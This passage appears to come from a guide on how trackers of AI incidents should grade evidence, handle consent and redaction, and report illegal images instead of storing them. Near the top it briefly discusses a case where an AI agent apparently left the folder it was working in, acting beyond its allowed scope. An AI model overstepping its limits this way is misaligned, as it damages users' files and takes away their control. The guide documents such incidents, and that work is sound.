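| Cause | Unknown | Unknown; vague instruction noted | Unknown | Company's explanation, partly corroborated |
| Frequency | Unknown | Unknown | At least once | Company's figure, unchecked |

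Sunday's backup contains the shortcut, which confirms part of the company's explanation. Only logs could show whether the agent recognised that it had left the duplicates folder. The company's frequency figure of 0.01% could still mean 200 sessions a week if it runs two million. The entry should quote the figure, attribute it to the company, and note that the company gave no counts.

### People who can't provide a transcript

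Ana had a backup service, knew how to record her screen and had time to answer an editor. A strict standard would favour people like Ana and leave out many others. The Berkeley Protocol warns that online evidence under-represents people with less access to technology or education. A woman who shares a phone with male relatives, for example, may be unable to discuss sexual violence online. People harmed by automated decisions may also have no exchange with the system to photograph, as when someone refused a loan by a scoring system gets only a letter.

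Grading reports is better than setting a minimum standard, because it lets a tracker publish a weak report without claiming more than the evidence supports. Publishing a weak report can also prompt other people to come forward, and an editor who sees five similar refusal letters from the same lender might notice a pattern that would not be visible in one.

But grading doesn't remove the bias. Researchers who want reliable data will probably keep only grades 4 and 5, which excludes the same people again. A low grade also looks like a judgement on the person's honesty, when it may only mean that the company held all the records. Trackers should therefore publish totals for every grade and say why the evidence for a fact is weak, such as whether the user had no access to the record or declined to share it.

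Editors can help people improve their evidence without special equipment. An editor could take a signed statement soon after the event, ask for exact dates and amounts, and look for a relative, colleague or letter that supports it. A detailed statement by a named witness would still be grade 1 until something corroborated it, but the editor should record that it is stronger than an anonymous post.

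The opposite objection is that accepting weak reports invites hoaxes, especially now that AI can produce a convincing document in minutes. Trackers can limit the damage by leaving grades 1 and 2 out of their headline totals. They should also withhold the names of private individuals accused in those reports, because even a clearly labelled allegation can ruin someone's reputation.

### Redaction, consent and illegal images

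The Berkeley Protocol says investigators should identify a person in their findings only if that person has consented and the identifying information serves a direct purpose. Many trackers could not follow this rule for executives or officials responsible for a system, whose names may be essential, but it is a sensible default for victims, users and bystanders. People who post in public have not thereby agreed to a permanent database entry, and a transcript can contain private details about people who never used the chatbot.

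Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames and user IDs before their system displayed posts for review, and chose language models that don't retain inputs for training. But their published examples link to the original posts, which show who wrote them. A long exact quotation can also identify the poster, because anyone can search for it. Trackers should paraphrase sensitive posts, publish a redacted copy, keep the original sealed, and hash both versions. They should cover names with solid blocks, because people can sometimes reverse a blur.

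If someone withdraws consent, the tracker can delete the transcript and keep the date, the system and a general description of the harm. An adult who doesn't want to hand over an intimate image can compute its hash on her own device and give the tracker only the hash. If she later shows the image to a court, the court can confirm that it is the file she reported.

A tracker generally can't lawfully keep sexual images of children, so the protocol's advice to quickly save anything likely to disappear does not apply to them. An editor who finds one should not download it, screenshot it, send it to a colleague or submit its address to a web archive. The editor should report the address at once to the police or a recognised hotline. In the United States, online services must report apparent abuse material they become aware of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and a tracker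 that accepts uploads should assume this duty applies to it.

The tracker's record should contain the time of the report, the hotline's reference number and a brief written description, but no image and no public link. If the hotline or the police confirm that the image was illegal, their confirmation can independently corroborate the report. A tool that automatically saves every image in a list of posts could store illegal ones before anyone has looked at them, so a tracker investigating an incident like Grok's should turn off image capture and save only text.
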